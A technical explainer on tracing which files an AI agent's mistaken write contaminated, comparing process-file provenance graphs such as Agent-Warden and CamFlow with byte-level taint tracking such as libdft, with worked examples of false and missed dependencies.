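# Byte-level taint tracking and process-file provenance graphs: which can say exactly what an agent's writes contaminated

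## What it means for a write to contaminate an output

Data provenance is the history of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Researchers study it in databases, scientific workflows and file systems. After a break-in, investigators who find an altered file use provenance to work out what altered it and what else changed as a result. Provenance now has a new use in tracing the mistakes of AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by running a command or editing a spreadsheet. If an agent writes a wrong figure to a file, other programs may read that file and write further files from it before anyone notices. Somebody then has to separate the files the mistake reached from unrelated files written on the same machine around the same time.

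### Processes, files and system calls

A process is a running program. It can change its own memory freely, but to access anything else it must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The call `read` copies bytes from a file into the process's memory, `write` copies bytes from memory to a file, `fork` creates a child process, and `execve` loads a new program into an existing process. A file is a set of stored bytes that can outlive the process that wrote it. On Unix-like systems one file can have several names, so *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) identifies each file by its device, an internal number and a version, which makes it possible to follow the file when it is renamed.

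An agent's decision to write a file usually passes through several steps before the file changes. The model emits a tool call, a structured request for an action. The software around the model starts a shell, which may start a Python interpreter, which makes the `write` call that changes the file. A log of tool calls and a log of processes therefore record different things. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a declared shell command does not prove that the process ran, and that a process number does not identify the agent action that requested it. Matching the two logs by timestamp is risky when several agents work at once. Wong and Chen prefer to leave a write unattributed rather than guess, because a wrong guess blames one agent for another agent's write.

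*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a blunter approach, used in a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The system treats the agent's commands as opaque and compares the working folder before and after each one. It also marks every file as current, stale or unverified. This comparison detects writes to files, but by itself it doesn't show which inputs each new file drew on.

### Tracing backward and forward

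Backward tracing starts from a symptom and identifies what could have produced it. King and Chen built BackTracker to do this. In one of their cases, the symptom was a modified copy of the login program, and BackTracker worked back through the log to the processes and files that could have affected it. Forward tracing starts from a cause and follows its effects.

Recovery after an attack often requires tracing both backward and forward. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) traces back from the symptoms to candidate sources, lets an administrator choose among them, and then traces forward to everything the chosen sources influenced. After an agent's bad edit, the investigator often already knows the source, because the log of tool calls records the file. In that case, most of the work is tracing forward.

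### A running example

An agent changes one price in `prices.csv` from 90 to 120. All the other prices are below 100. A single report process then reads three files in full, `prices.csv`, `staff.csv` and `notes.txt`, before it writes anything. Only after that does it write its three outputs:

- `invoice.pdf`, from the prices
- `rota.pdf`, from the staff list
- `summary.txt`, a copy of the notes, plus a fixed warning line if any price exceeds 100

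*PROV2R* (Stamatogiannakis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues) describes a similar case, in which one conversion program turns three input files into three outputs, each derived from exactly one input. The warning line makes the case here harder because two inputs affect the summary, and no text from one of them is ever copied into it. The process also reads everything before its first write, so no input can be ruled out as an influence for having been read too late.

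### The counterfactual definition

An output is contaminated if it would have been different without the agent's write. *LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) takes this idea from the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, who held that an event depends causally on an earlier event if the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. *LDX* applies this to software by changing a value at one point in a program's run and checking whether the output changes at a later point.

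To put this a little more exactly, let *P*(*x*, *z*) be the contents of one output when the process runs on input files *x*, where *z* stands for everything else that can vary between runs, such as the clock, random numbers and the order in which outside events arrive. Let *x*₁ be the input files with the agent's write and *x*₀ the same files without it. Then:

**the output is contaminated if and only if *P*(*x*₁, *z*) ≠ *P*(*x*₀, *z*)**

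Both runs must have the same *z*. Software that makes PDFs commonly stamps the creation time into the file, so two runs a minute apart could produce different rota PDFs from the same staff list. A naive comparison would wrongly show contamination. Kwon and colleagues deal with this by giving the second run the first run's system-call results wherever the two runs align.

Under this definition, the invoice is contaminated because it would carry a price of 90 instead of 120 without the write. The rota is clean because it would be the same. The summary is also contaminated, even though it contains nothing copied from `prices.csv`, because no other price is above 100 and so it would have had no warning line without the write.

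Whether a write contaminates an output depends on the value written and on the rest of the data. If some other item had already cost 150, the warning would have appeared with or without the agent's write, so the summary would not be contaminated. If the agent had written 95 instead of 120, the invoice would be wrong but the summary would be unaffected.

Kwon and colleagues also grade causes by strength. A cause is strong if any change to the source changes the output, and weak if many source values lead to the same output. The link from price to warning line is weak, since 101, 120 and 5,000 all print the same words. Kwon and colleagues set weak causes aside because an attacker can do little with them. For example, someone who sees only the warning learns almost nothing about the price. This is reasonable for detecting leaks and attacks but a poor choice for repairing files, because a false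 warning needs correcting no matter how many prices could have triggered it.

### Dependencies between whole files

Trackers mostly identify which inputs an output depends on, which is slightly different from identifying which outputs a write contaminated. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) defines part of a database query's output as dependent on part of its input if changing that part of the input may change that part of the output. In its example, one weight in a table of protein weights is negative by mistake, which makes an average negative too. That average depends on the weights that went into it and on the identifier fields that the query compared to decide which weights to average, even though no identifier enters the sum. It does not depend on the proteins' names.

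With whole files as the parts, the example has three inputs and three outputs, so nine possible pairs. Four of them are real:

| | `invoice.pdf` | `rota.pdf` | `summary.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.csv` | real | none | real |
| `staff.csv` | none | real | none |
| `notes.txt` | none | none | real |

The two questions have the same answer here, because both outputs that depend on `prices.csv` are also contaminated. The answers differ if the agent writes 95. The summary still depends on the prices, since a higher price would have added the warning, but this write doesn't change the summary. So even a perfectly accurate list of dependencies can include files that the write didn't contaminate.

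Cheney and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest correct set of dependencies, even for a small database query language, so they use methods that may include too much. Checking whether a single write affected the output is easier in principle, because it concerns one change and not every possible change. We can restore the 90, run the process again and compare the outputs. In practice, this requires the original inputs, the original value of everything in *z*, and a process that can safely run twice. If the first run emailed the invoice to a customer, for example, the second run must not email it again.

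An ordinary log does not solve this problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, separates what a step *used* from what it *depended on*. A step used a document if the surrounding software supplied it, which a log can record directly. It depended on the document only if it would have behaved differently without it, and establishing that takes a replay, a deliberate removal or some form of information-flow tracking. The documents and other artifacts a step used include every one it depended on, but may include others. Knowing that the report process used all three of its input files is therefore not enough to identify the four real pairs among the nine.

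### False dependencies, missed dependencies and how to count them

A tracker can go wrong in two ways. It can report an influence that did not occur, which is a false dependency, or fail to report one that did, which is a missed dependency. Let *R* be the set of real dependencies and *T* the set that the tracker reports. Then:

**precision = |*T* ∩ *R*| / |*T*|**, the share of reported dependencies that are real

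**recall = |*T* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|**, the share of real dependencies that the tracker reports

An exact tracker scores 100% on both precision and recall, but it is easy to score 100% on one at the expense of the other. A tracker that reported all nine pairs would have perfect recall and a precision of 4/9, or about 44%. If it reported only the link from `prices.csv` to the invoice, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be 1/4.

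The same formulas work for contaminated outputs instead of pairs, but the results can be quite different. Marking all three outputs as contaminated gives a precision of 2/3, because two of the three are. A published accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

Papers also define "precise" differently. In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010) call an analysis precise if it neither overtaints nor undertaints. Yan and Yin use "precise" to mean only that there are no false positives, and "sound" to mean no false negatives. Yan and Yin surveyed existing taint-analysis systems and found that every one fell short on soundness or precision.

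### Two ways of tracking

One approach logs processes' system calls from outside and builds a provenance graph, a record of which processes and files influenced which others. *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for investigating attacks, uses a typical definition in which each node is a process, a file or a network connection, and each edge is a system-call event that points the way the data flowed. A process-file graph represents each whole process and each whole file, or file version, as a single node. To answer the forward question, an investigator starts at `prices.csv` and follows the arrows. The method works on unmodified programs and usually slows them only moderately, but as Stamatogiannakis and colleagues note, it treats each program as a black box. According to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), it is likely to produce more false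 dependencies than taint analysis.

Taint tracking, also called dynamic information-flow tracking, follows data inside a process. It tags data, down to single bytes, and copies the tags as instructions move or combine that data. The tracker tags data at a source, here the changed price, and an investigator reads the tags at a sink, here the bytes of each output file. The tags can distinguish the rota from the invoice even though one process wrote both. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues describe the method's runtime overhead as extremely high. It also has a weakness in principle. Kwon and colleagues consider following data from instruction to instruction only an approximation of the counterfactual test. The approximation can fail on outputs like the warning line in `summary.txt`.

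### Why an exact answer matters for repair

An investigator who only wants to understand an incident can tolerate some wrong entries in a list of contaminated outputs, but someone reversing the damage will act on every entry. The crudest remedy is to restore a snapshot of the whole file system from before the bad write, but Goel and colleagues observe that this discards all the good work done since. Their system undoes only the operations that depend on the bad event. They designed it for system administration mistakes as well as attacks, and an agent's wrong price resembles such a mistake more than an intrusion. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) similarly aims to undo an adversary's changes and keep the legitimate ones.

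Selective repair depends on an accurate list of what to revert. Goel and colleagues write that cautious rules mark legitimate operations as bad, so people lose data, while lenient rules miss some of the damage. In the example, a false dependency from the prices to the rota would lead someone to revert a correct rota. That does little harm if the process can write the rota again, but more if a manager has since swapped two shifts by hand, because the swaps would be lost. A missed dependency from the prices to the summary would leave the warning line in place after the price had gone back to 90, and nothing in the file would look wrong.

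Few agents that keep memory and other state over long periods have records good enough for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that most work on provenance amounts to static logging and does not maintain the lineage required for deletion and rollback. Errors in the lineage also spread. If a payroll program reads the rota, a false mark on the rota passes to whatever payroll writes. A forward trace that wrongly stops short of the summary also misses the files that other programs made from it.

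## How process-and-file graphs infer dependencies, and why many are false

In a process-file graph, each system call that could have carried an influence adds an edge. Five kinds of call supply most of the edges:

- `fork` adds an edge from the parent process to the child, because the child starts with a copy of the parent's memory.
- `execve` adds a new node for the process with its new program, and an edge to it from the old node. Some systems also add an edge from the program file.
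- `read` adds an edge from the file to the process.
- `write` adds an edge from the process to the file.
- `rename` changes a file's name but moves no data, so the file keeps its history.

In the running example, the log would contain seven relevant events:

1. The agent writes `prices.csv`.
2. The report process reads `prices.csv`.
3. It reads `staff.csv`.
4. It reads `notes.txt`.
5. It writes `invoice.pdf`.
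6. It writes `rota.pdf`.
7. It writes `summary.txt`.

To trace forward from the wrong price, an investigator starts a list of suspects with only `prices.csv` on it, then goes through the log in time order, adding whatever is at the other end of each edge that starts at a suspect. Event 2 adds the report process. Events 3 and 4 add nothing, because the staff list and the notes are not suspects. Events 5, 6 and 7 add all three outputs, including the clean rota.

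In 2003, King and Chen's BackTracker ran this procedure in reverse, from the last event in the log to the first. In *SoK*, a survey of system auditing, Inam, Chen and colleagues describe BackTracker as the first demonstration of provenance for investigating break-ins. Later systems differ from it more in how they collect system calls than in what they infer from them. *Minos* (2026) uses four language-model agents to search backward for the origin of an attack, but its graph still has processes and files as nodes and system calls as edges.

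BackTracker watched a virtual machine from outside. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) introduced CamFlow, which records events from inside the Linux kernel. It uses the kernel's security hooks, the points in the code where the kernel decides whether to allow an access. This lets it cover the whole system from start-up to shutdown, rather than only selected programs. Full capture slowed a build of the Linux kernel by 2% and a simulated mail server by 11%.

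### What the order of events rules out

A process's action cannot depend on a later event. If the report process had written the rota before it opened `prices.csv`, the forward trace would have left the rota out. For the same reason, the trace leaves out a program that read `prices.csv` the day before the agent changed it.

A graph with only one node per file loses this information. Suppose a process reads a file and then writes to it. The graph has an edge from the file to the process and another back to the file, so someone following the arrows could conclude that the old contents depended on the new ones. Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018) explain in *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* that the usual remedy is to create a separate node for each version of a process or file. Their system creates a new version whenever a process or file that has already sent information receives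 more. If a process reads file A, writes file B and then reads file C, the last read creates a new version of the process. B has an edge only from the old version, so no path leads from C to B.

Each version of a process also has an edge from the version before it, because a process keeps its memory from one call to the next. The graph therefore connects everything a process has read to everything it writes afterward. Even if the process discarded every byte of the price list an hour ago, the graph still connects the price list to whatever the process writes next.

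Nothing in the log justifies removing that connection. The log shows only that the report process read some bytes from one file and later wrote some bytes to another. In between, the process copied, compared and combined data using ordinary instructions, which make no system calls, so the log doesn't record them. Any edge a designer left out might represent a real influence, so designers usually keep them all. As a result, every output of a process is treated as depending on every earlier input, as Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar describe in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*.

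### Agent-Warden

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of inference to AI agents. A log of tool calls does not show every process, so Agent-Warden collects events from the kernel using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Agent-Warden ignores failed system calls and counts a read or write only if it transferred at least one byte.

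Agent-Warden gives each process and each regular file a one-bit tag. The agent's own process starts with a 1 and everything unconnected with it starts with a 0. Four rules then spread the 1s:

- Process derivation: a child process inherits its parent's tag, and a process keeps its tag when it loads a new program.
- Entity propagation: when a tagged process writes to a file, the file becomes tagged.
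- Read-based propagation: when an untagged process reads from a tagged file, the process becomes tagged.
- Exit-triggered aggregation: when a tagged child process ends, its parent becomes tagged.

Cui and colleagues express all four as a single update. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be a row of 0s and 1s that holds the tag of every process and file just before event *t*. Let *C*⁽ᵗ⁾ be a square matrix of 0s with a single 1, in the row of whatever the influence comes from and the column of whatever it goes to. Then:

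**τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ *C*⁽ᵗ⁾)**

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplying and "or" in place of adding. The product has a 1 in the receiver's position if the sender has a tag, and is all 0s otherwise. ∨ means "or", applied position by position, so the new row keeps every 1 from the old row and may gain one more. A rename leaves the row unchanged.

Here are the tags in the running example, assuming that somebody other than the agent started the report process:

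| After this event | agent | `prices.csv` | report process | `invoice.pdf` | `rota.pdf` | `summary.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| agent writes the prices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| process reads the prices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| process reads the staff list and notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| process writes the invoice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| process writes the rota | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
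| process writes the summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent-Warden copies tags, but it gives the whole process one tag and does not follow the data inside it, so this is not byte-level taint tracking. The tags give the same answer as a search of the stored graph, but immediately. That speed can matter when a monitor must stop a file from leaving the machine. Pasquier and colleagues report that an earlier system, which searched the graph before each network transmission, took 21 milliseconds or more even on a relatively small graph.

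The update never turns a 1 back into a 0. Suppose someone notices the mistake, opens `prices.csv` in an editor and restores the 90. The editor has read a tagged file, so the corrected file is tagged too, and so is every report anyone makes from it.

One bit also can't distinguish one of the agent's writes from another. If the agent made one bad edit and fifty good ones, all 51 files have the same tag. To find what the bad edit alone affected, an investigator has to trace forward through the individual edges, which Agent-Warden sends out of the kernel as events occur.

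#### The file-mediated test

Cui and colleagues tested whether Agent-Warden could follow an influence through a file to a process that the agent had not started. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, which the `mv` command then renamed. A monitoring script unconnected to the agent read the renamed file with `cat`. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain, while Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's model calls and tool calls, had no record of what the monitoring script did. In the workload they plotted, an independent process accessed one of the agent's files tens of seconds after the agent's main task had ended.

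Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each of two ways of storing the tags, on both x86-64 and ARM64 processors, and inspected the resulting graphs by hand. All 120 runs reproduced the expected chain. This is good evidence that the four rules work as designed on a chain they had laid out in advance. The test doesn't measure false dependencies, because they did not count what the rules tagged wrongly.

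The overhead test repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. On the x86-64 machine, the total time rose by 0.2% when Agent-Warden kept the tags in a table indexed by process number, and by 1.1% when it attached them to the kernel's records of processes and files. On the slower ARM64 machine, both methods added 3.5%.

#### The exit rule

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule over-approximates. It is meant to keep short-lived helper processes connected to whatever started them. It also compensates for routes that Agent-Warden does not record, such as a pipe that carries a helper's output back to its parent. But the rule tags the parent even if the parent never used that output.

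A tag can spread to many unrelated files. Suppose a scheduler starts the report process every night along with other overnight jobs. When the report process ends, the scheduler becomes tagged. Every job it starts afterwards inherits the tag, and so does every file those jobs write, whether or not the jobs opened a price list.

Cui and colleagues mention a related problem with orphaned processes. If the original parent has exited, the tag may pass to the process that adopts the orphan, such as `systemd`. On many Linux machines `systemd` also starts the background services, so under the derivation rule each service it started afterward would begin with a tag.

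### The n-by-m problem

Even without an exit rule, the graph cannot show which inputs affected which outputs. Suppose a process reads *n* files and then writes *m* files. The graph has *n* edges into the process node and *m* edges out, but no record of which incoming edges relate to which outgoing ones. Every input therefore has a path to every output, and we infer *n* × *m* dependencies from the graph.

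Carata, Akoush and colleagues named this the n-by-m problem in *A Primer on Provenance*. They point out that recording every read and write does not solve it, because the record still does not show which reads affected which write.

If *k* of the reported pairs are real, the precision is *k*/(*n* × *m*). In the simplest case, each output comes from exactly one input, so *k* = *m* and the precision is 1/*n*. For a program that reads 1,000 files and then writes a converted copy of each, the precision is 0.1%.

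Timestamps help if the program writes each copy before it reads the next file. The first output can then depend only on the first input, the second output on the first two inputs, and so on. The graph contains 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input-output pairs, of which *n* are real dependencies, so the precision is 2/(*n* + 1). For 1,000 files this is 0.2%, roughly double the precision without timestamps, but almost every reported dependency is still false.

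In the running example *n* and *m* are both 3. The graph reports all nine pairs, and five of them are false:

| | `invoice.pdf` | `rota.pdf` | `summary.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.csv` | real | false | real |
| `staff.csv` | false | real | false |
| `notes.txt` | false | false | real |

The forward trace from `prices.csv` flags all three outputs and is wrong only about the rota. It correctly flags the summary, a strength of the method, because a path through the process node covers any influence inside the process, including the decision to print the warning line.

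These results depend partly on the order in which the program happens to read and write files. Suppose it used the prices in the same way, but read the staff list and wrote the rota first, then read the other two files and wrote the invoice and the summary. The graph would report seven pairs instead of nine, and the forward trace would correctly flag only the invoice and the summary.

Extra inputs mainly harm backward tracing. Carata and colleagues give the example of a Python script that copies one file to another. The interpreter first loads its own modules from disk, so the graph links the copy to each of them as well as to the original file. Anyone tracing where the copy came from has to sift through them. The number of outputs matters more when tracing forward from a bad file. If a process reads the price list and writes 300 files, only one of which uses the prices, the forward trace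 has 299 wrong entries, however few files the process read.

Treating each thread of a process separately does not solve the problem either. Pasquier and colleagues extended CamFlow to do this in 2018, but the threads of a process share its memory, and CamFlow treats information as always flowing between that memory and each thread. If one thread reads the prices and another later writes the rota, the graph still contains the false dependency. Dividing a process by task, such as one request at a time, can do better, but the system then has to identify where each task begins and ends.

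### How the errors multiply

The report process can do only limited harm because it runs briefly and writes three files. But Hossain and colleagues observe that long-running programs such as browsers, mail readers and network servers generate most of the activity on today's systems. Suppose a conversion server handles 1,000 requests, each reading one file and writing one, and the hundredth request reads the bad file. Only that request's output is contaminated, but the graph also flags the 900 files the server writes afterwards, so the precision of the forward trace is 1/901, or about 0.1%. An agent that runs through a long session has the same problem, since reading one bad file early on makes everything it writes later suspect.

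Some files link processes that otherwise have little to do with each other. The `bash` shell stores past commands in `.bash_history`, which many shell processes read and write. Hossain and colleagues use it as an example of a file that makes every reader depend on every earlier writer. They warn that a simple forward trace can produce a graph with millions of nodes.

Errors also compound as one program reads another's output. Take the proportions from the running example, where a process writes three files and two of them really depend on the bad input. Suppose a separate process of the same kind reads each of those three files, another reads each of its outputs, and so on. After *h* steps the graph flags 3ʰ files. A file is really contaminated only if every link leading to it is real, which is true of 2ʰ files. The precision at step *h* is therefore (2/3)ʰ:

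| Step | Files flagged | Really contaminated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20% |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 13% |

Real programs are less regular than this, and the chains would often meet at the same files. But in this example, the share of wrong entries grows from one in three for a single process, which might seem tolerable, to nearly seven in eight by the fifth step.

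Researchers call this growth dependency explosion. Hossain and colleagues measured it on attacks that an independent team had staged for DARPA, the US defence research agency. For the ten attacks they compared, simple forward tracing produced graphs of 11 to 59,967 nodes, with 111,082 nodes in total. Their system, MORSE, reduced the total to 2,833 and, by their account, lost nothing relevant. If that is right, more than 97% of the nodes in the simple graphs were irrelevant to the attacks.

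That percentage is not quite a rate of false dependencies, because something can be contaminated without being relevant to an investigator. In one of the attacks, ransomware encrypted files in a user's home directory shortly before the user backed up the whole directory to another machine. The backup copies of the encrypted files add little to an account of the attack, but anyone repairing the damage needs to know about them.

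MORSE achieves much of its reduction by gradually weakening its suspicion tags, which would not work for an agent's mistake. If a process looks benign, the tag it picked up from suspicious data moves halfway back to normal every quarter of a second. Hossain and colleagues reason that an exploit usually succeeds or fails very soon after a program reads it. The tag also weakens whenever such a process writes a file, so by the third file in a chain it no longer counts as suspicious. But a wrong price written by an agent is still just as wrong an hour later, or after it has been copied into a third file.

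*A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers who work with security monitoring products thought a graph should ideally have around 10 to 100 edges. Provenance graphs can have more than a million. Compressing the log saves storage but does not make the dependencies more accurate. Inam and colleagues compared eight methods of reducing logs, and the most aggressive one removed 87.3% of the data. That method aims to discard records without changing what depends on what, so the false dependencies remain along with the real ones.

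### Real influences that the graph misses

Even with many false dependencies, the graph can still miss real ones. Anything it does not flag is sure to be clean only if every influence passes through an event that the system records.

A program can map a file into its memory with `mmap` and then use the contents through ordinary memory instructions, without calling `read` or `write`. Cui and colleagues say that Agent-Warden does not cover memory-mapped files. If the report process mapped `prices.csv` instead of reading it, Agent-Warden would have no edge from the file to the process. It would flag none of the three outputs, and its recall for contaminated outputs would drop from 100% to zero.

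CamFlow records that a process has mapped a file or shares memory with another process, but it cannot record each access to that memory. Pasquier and colleagues therefore have it treat every flow into or out of the process as a flow into or out of the shared memory too. This catches influences that Agent-Warden would miss, but also produces more false dependencies. If two programs share memory only to keep a common counter, CamFlow treats everything that one of them reads as a possible influence on the other.

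Another gap comes from `io_uring`, a Linux interface that lets a program queue many file operations for the kernel, which can run them in its own threads without a separate system call for each. Moore (2021), in *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring*, a message to the Linux audit mailing list, explains that these operations can therefore appear in the audit log with no matching system-call record. A tracker that relies on `read` and `write` calls would miss the data flow. The patch in Moore (2021), *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, gives the operations their own audit records, although kernel developers can exempt individual operations. Agent-Warden does not yet cover `io_uring` either.

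Whole-system capture is complete only if its hooks intercept every information flow. CamFlow uses Linux's security hooks, which developers originally created to control access, not to track information. Pasquier and colleagues cite an analysis of the kernel's source code which found that adding a few hooks would be enough to intercept every flow between kernel objects. They maintain a patch that adds hooks for this purpose, so an unpatched kernel offers a weaker guarantee. Users can also configure CamFlow to skip certain files or events to save space, which makes the record incomplete.

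A single command can cause both a missed dependency and a false one. Suppose a user with no connection to the agent types `cat prices.csv | ./make_invoice > invoice.pdf`. The shell starts both programs, and `cat` sends the prices to `make_invoice` through a pipe. Agent-Warden tags `cat` because `prices.csv` is tagged. It does not yet follow pipes, so `make_invoice` and the contaminated invoice remain untagged. When `cat` ends, the exit rule tags the shell. The next command the user runs inherits the tag, even if it only prints the date.

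An agent can influence a process without passing it any data. Suppose a payment script runs only if a file called `approved` exists, and the agent creates that file by mistake and leaves it empty. The agent has written no bytes and the script has read none, so Agent-Warden's rules add no edge between them, even though the payment would not have happened without the agent's action.

Tags can also disappear, because Agent-Warden keeps a file's tag only while the kernel has a record of that file in memory. A restart removes the tag, and a severe memory shortage can too. If the machine restarted overnight and the report process ran the next morning, `prices.csv` would no longer have a tag, and neither would the invoice with the wrong price.

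## How byte-level taint tracking follows data through memory

To find out which inputs reached which outputs, a tracker has to follow the data between system calls, while the process copies and combines it using ordinary instructions. *Challenges and Opportunities for Practical and Effective Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Brant, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the 1970s, when researchers first proposed it for enforcing policies on secrecy and trust.

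Most programs arrive on a machine as compiled code, so many trackers add their own instructions while the program runs, a technique called dynamic binary instrumentation. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) describes a widely reused library that does this with Pin, Intel's instrumentation tool. Just before a sequence of instructions runs for the first time, libdft works out what data each instruction moves or combines and inserts code to update the tags accordingly. Pin caches the expanded sequence, so libdft inspects it only once, but the inserted code runs every time the program's own instructions do, which is why the method is slow.

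### Shadow memory and shadow registers

A program may use all eight bits of a byte, which leaves no room for a tag, so the tracker keeps tags in a separate region called shadow memory. This region has a slot for every byte of the program's memory.

With one-bit tags, shadow memory can be a single array of bits. The tag for address *a* is in byte ⌊*a*/8⌋ of the array, at bit position *a* mod 8. For address 1,003, that is bit 3 of byte 125. The calculation is short, which matters because the tracker repeats it for almost every memory access.

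Data also passes through registers, the small storage slots inside the processor used for most arithmetic, so a tracker needs shadow registers to hold their tags. For each thread, libdft keeps four tags for each of the eight general-purpose registers on a 32-bit x86 processor, one per byte. Some registers overlap. Clause, Li and Orso's *Dytan* gives the example of `al`, which is another name for the lowest byte of `eax`. If a tracker kept separate tags for the two names, a program could write tagged data to `al`, read it back through `eax` and lose the tag.

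The original libdft does not follow data through floating-point and vector registers. When an instruction stores a result from one of these registers in memory, libdft clears the tag at that location. Programs often copy blocks of data through vector registers, so libdft can lose track of tainted data during a copy. stevens-s3lab's *libdft*, a version for 64-bit programs, adds basic support for vector instructions. tosanjay's *libdft-dr* rebuilds the 64-bit design on DynamoRIO, an alternative to Pin.

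Kemerlis and colleagues chose to tag individual bytes as a compromise between larger and smaller units, and because a byte is the smallest unit that most processors can address. If each 4,096-byte memory page had only one tag, moving a single tagged byte into a page would also tag the other 4,095. Tagging each bit would require eight tags per byte and much more complicated rules for arithmetic.

### Applying tags at a read

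When a process calls `read`, it specifies a file and supplies a buffer, an area of memory for the kernel to fill. After the call returns the number of bytes copied, the tracker tags exactly that many bytes in the buffer. If the process requests 4,096 bytes but only 600 remain in the file, the tracker tags 600.

Other system calls can overwrite tagged memory. If a process requests the time, the kernel may write it over bytes that previously held a price. Unless the user has chosen that call as a source, libdft clears the tags on the bytes the kernel writes, so that the time doesn't keep the price's tag.

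### Propagation rules

Let *T*(*x*) be the set of tags on location *x*, which may be a byte of memory or a byte of a register. The basic rules are:

| Operation | Example | New tags |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | *a* ← *b* | *T*(*a*) = *T*(*b*) |
| Arithmetic on two values | *a* ← *a* + *b* | *T*(*a*) = *T*(*a*) ∪ *T*(*b*) |
| Arithmetic with a constant | *a* ← *a* + 5 | *T*(*a*) does not change |
| Constant load | *a* ← 5 | *T*(*a*) = ∅ |
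| Clearing idiom | *a* ← *a* xor *a* | *T*(*a*) = ∅ |

Constants inside the program have no tags. Copying replaces the old tags along with the old data, so a tag can disappear. If someone deletes the 120 in an editor and types 90, the new digits come from the keyboard and have no tag from the old price. Agent-Warden's process tags cannot disappear, so a corrected price list keeps its tag in that system.

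The idiom for clearing a register needs its own rule. Exclusive-or (`xor`) compares two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so `xor eax, eax` always sets the register to zero, and compilers often use it for that purpose. The general arithmetic rule would leave the old tags on the zero, even though the result doesn't depend on the old value. Clause and colleagues searched the x86 manuals for instructions like this.

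An instruction can also have several effects that need different tags. The instruction `push eax` stores the contents of `eax` on the stack, a working area of memory, and moves the stack pointer down by four bytes. Only the stored value depends on `eax`, so a tracker that tagged both would wrongly mark the pointer as derived from the data. Such cases are common enough that 45 of libdft's 92 tag-updating routines deal with special instructions.

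Designers disagree about whether tags should carry through table lookups. Suppose a program capitalizes a tagged letter by using it as a position in a table. The capital depends on the original letter, but the program copies it from the table, which has no tags. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues built *PROV2R* on a tracker with an option to add the position's tag to the result.

### Six instructions by hand

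Suppose the report process has two values in memory: a price of 120 from `prices.csv`, stored at `price`, and a shift length of 8 from `staff.csv`, stored at `hours`. Each is a one-byte number, to keep the arithmetic short. The program uses register A to add a fixed delivery charge of 5 to the price, and stores the result in `total` for the invoice. It then reuses A to copy the shift length into `shift` for the rota. P marks data from the prices, and S marks data from the staff list.

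| Instruction | Value in A | Tags on A | Tags on `total` | Tags on `shift` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| A ← `price` | 120 | {P} | ∅ | ∅ |
| A ← A + 5 | 125 | {P} | ∅ | ∅ |
| `total` ← A | 125 | {P} | {P} | ∅ |
| A ← A xor A | 0 | ∅ | {P} | ∅ |
| A ← A + `hours` | 8 | {S} | {P} | ∅ |
| `shift` ← A | 8 | {S} | {P} | {S} |

Both numbers passed through the same register of the same process, but their tags remain separate. A process-file graph would link both inputs to both results.

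The result depends on the fourth instruction. Without the clearing rule, A would still have the tag P after the `xor`. Adding the shift length would give A the tags {P, S}, and the last instruction would copy both to `shift`. The tracker would falsely report that the rota depends on the prices.

When the process passes its results to `write`, the tracker looks up the tags on the bytes in the output buffer. If the buffer contains `shift`, the tracker reports a dependency on the staff list but not on the prices.

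### How much a tag can record

The simplest tag is a single bit. A tracker can use it to tell whether an output byte came from a chosen source, but not which source if several share the bit. With one bit for each byte, the shadow memory that holds the tags is one-eighth the size of the memory it covers. Linux usually allows a 32-bit process 3 GB of addresses, so libdft reserves 384 MB of address space for one-bit tags. The same flat layout on a 64-bit machine would need 32 TB, so 64-bit trackers have to create shadow memory only for the regions that the program uses.

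A tracker can tell input files apart by using a bitset, a row of bits with one bit per file, as the tag. Combining two tags is still fast when the bitsets are short, because it takes a single "or" operation. The original libdft offers eight tag bits per byte of data, which is enough for eight files and doubles the memory. For a conversion program that reads 1,000 files, each byte of data would need 125 bytes of tag.

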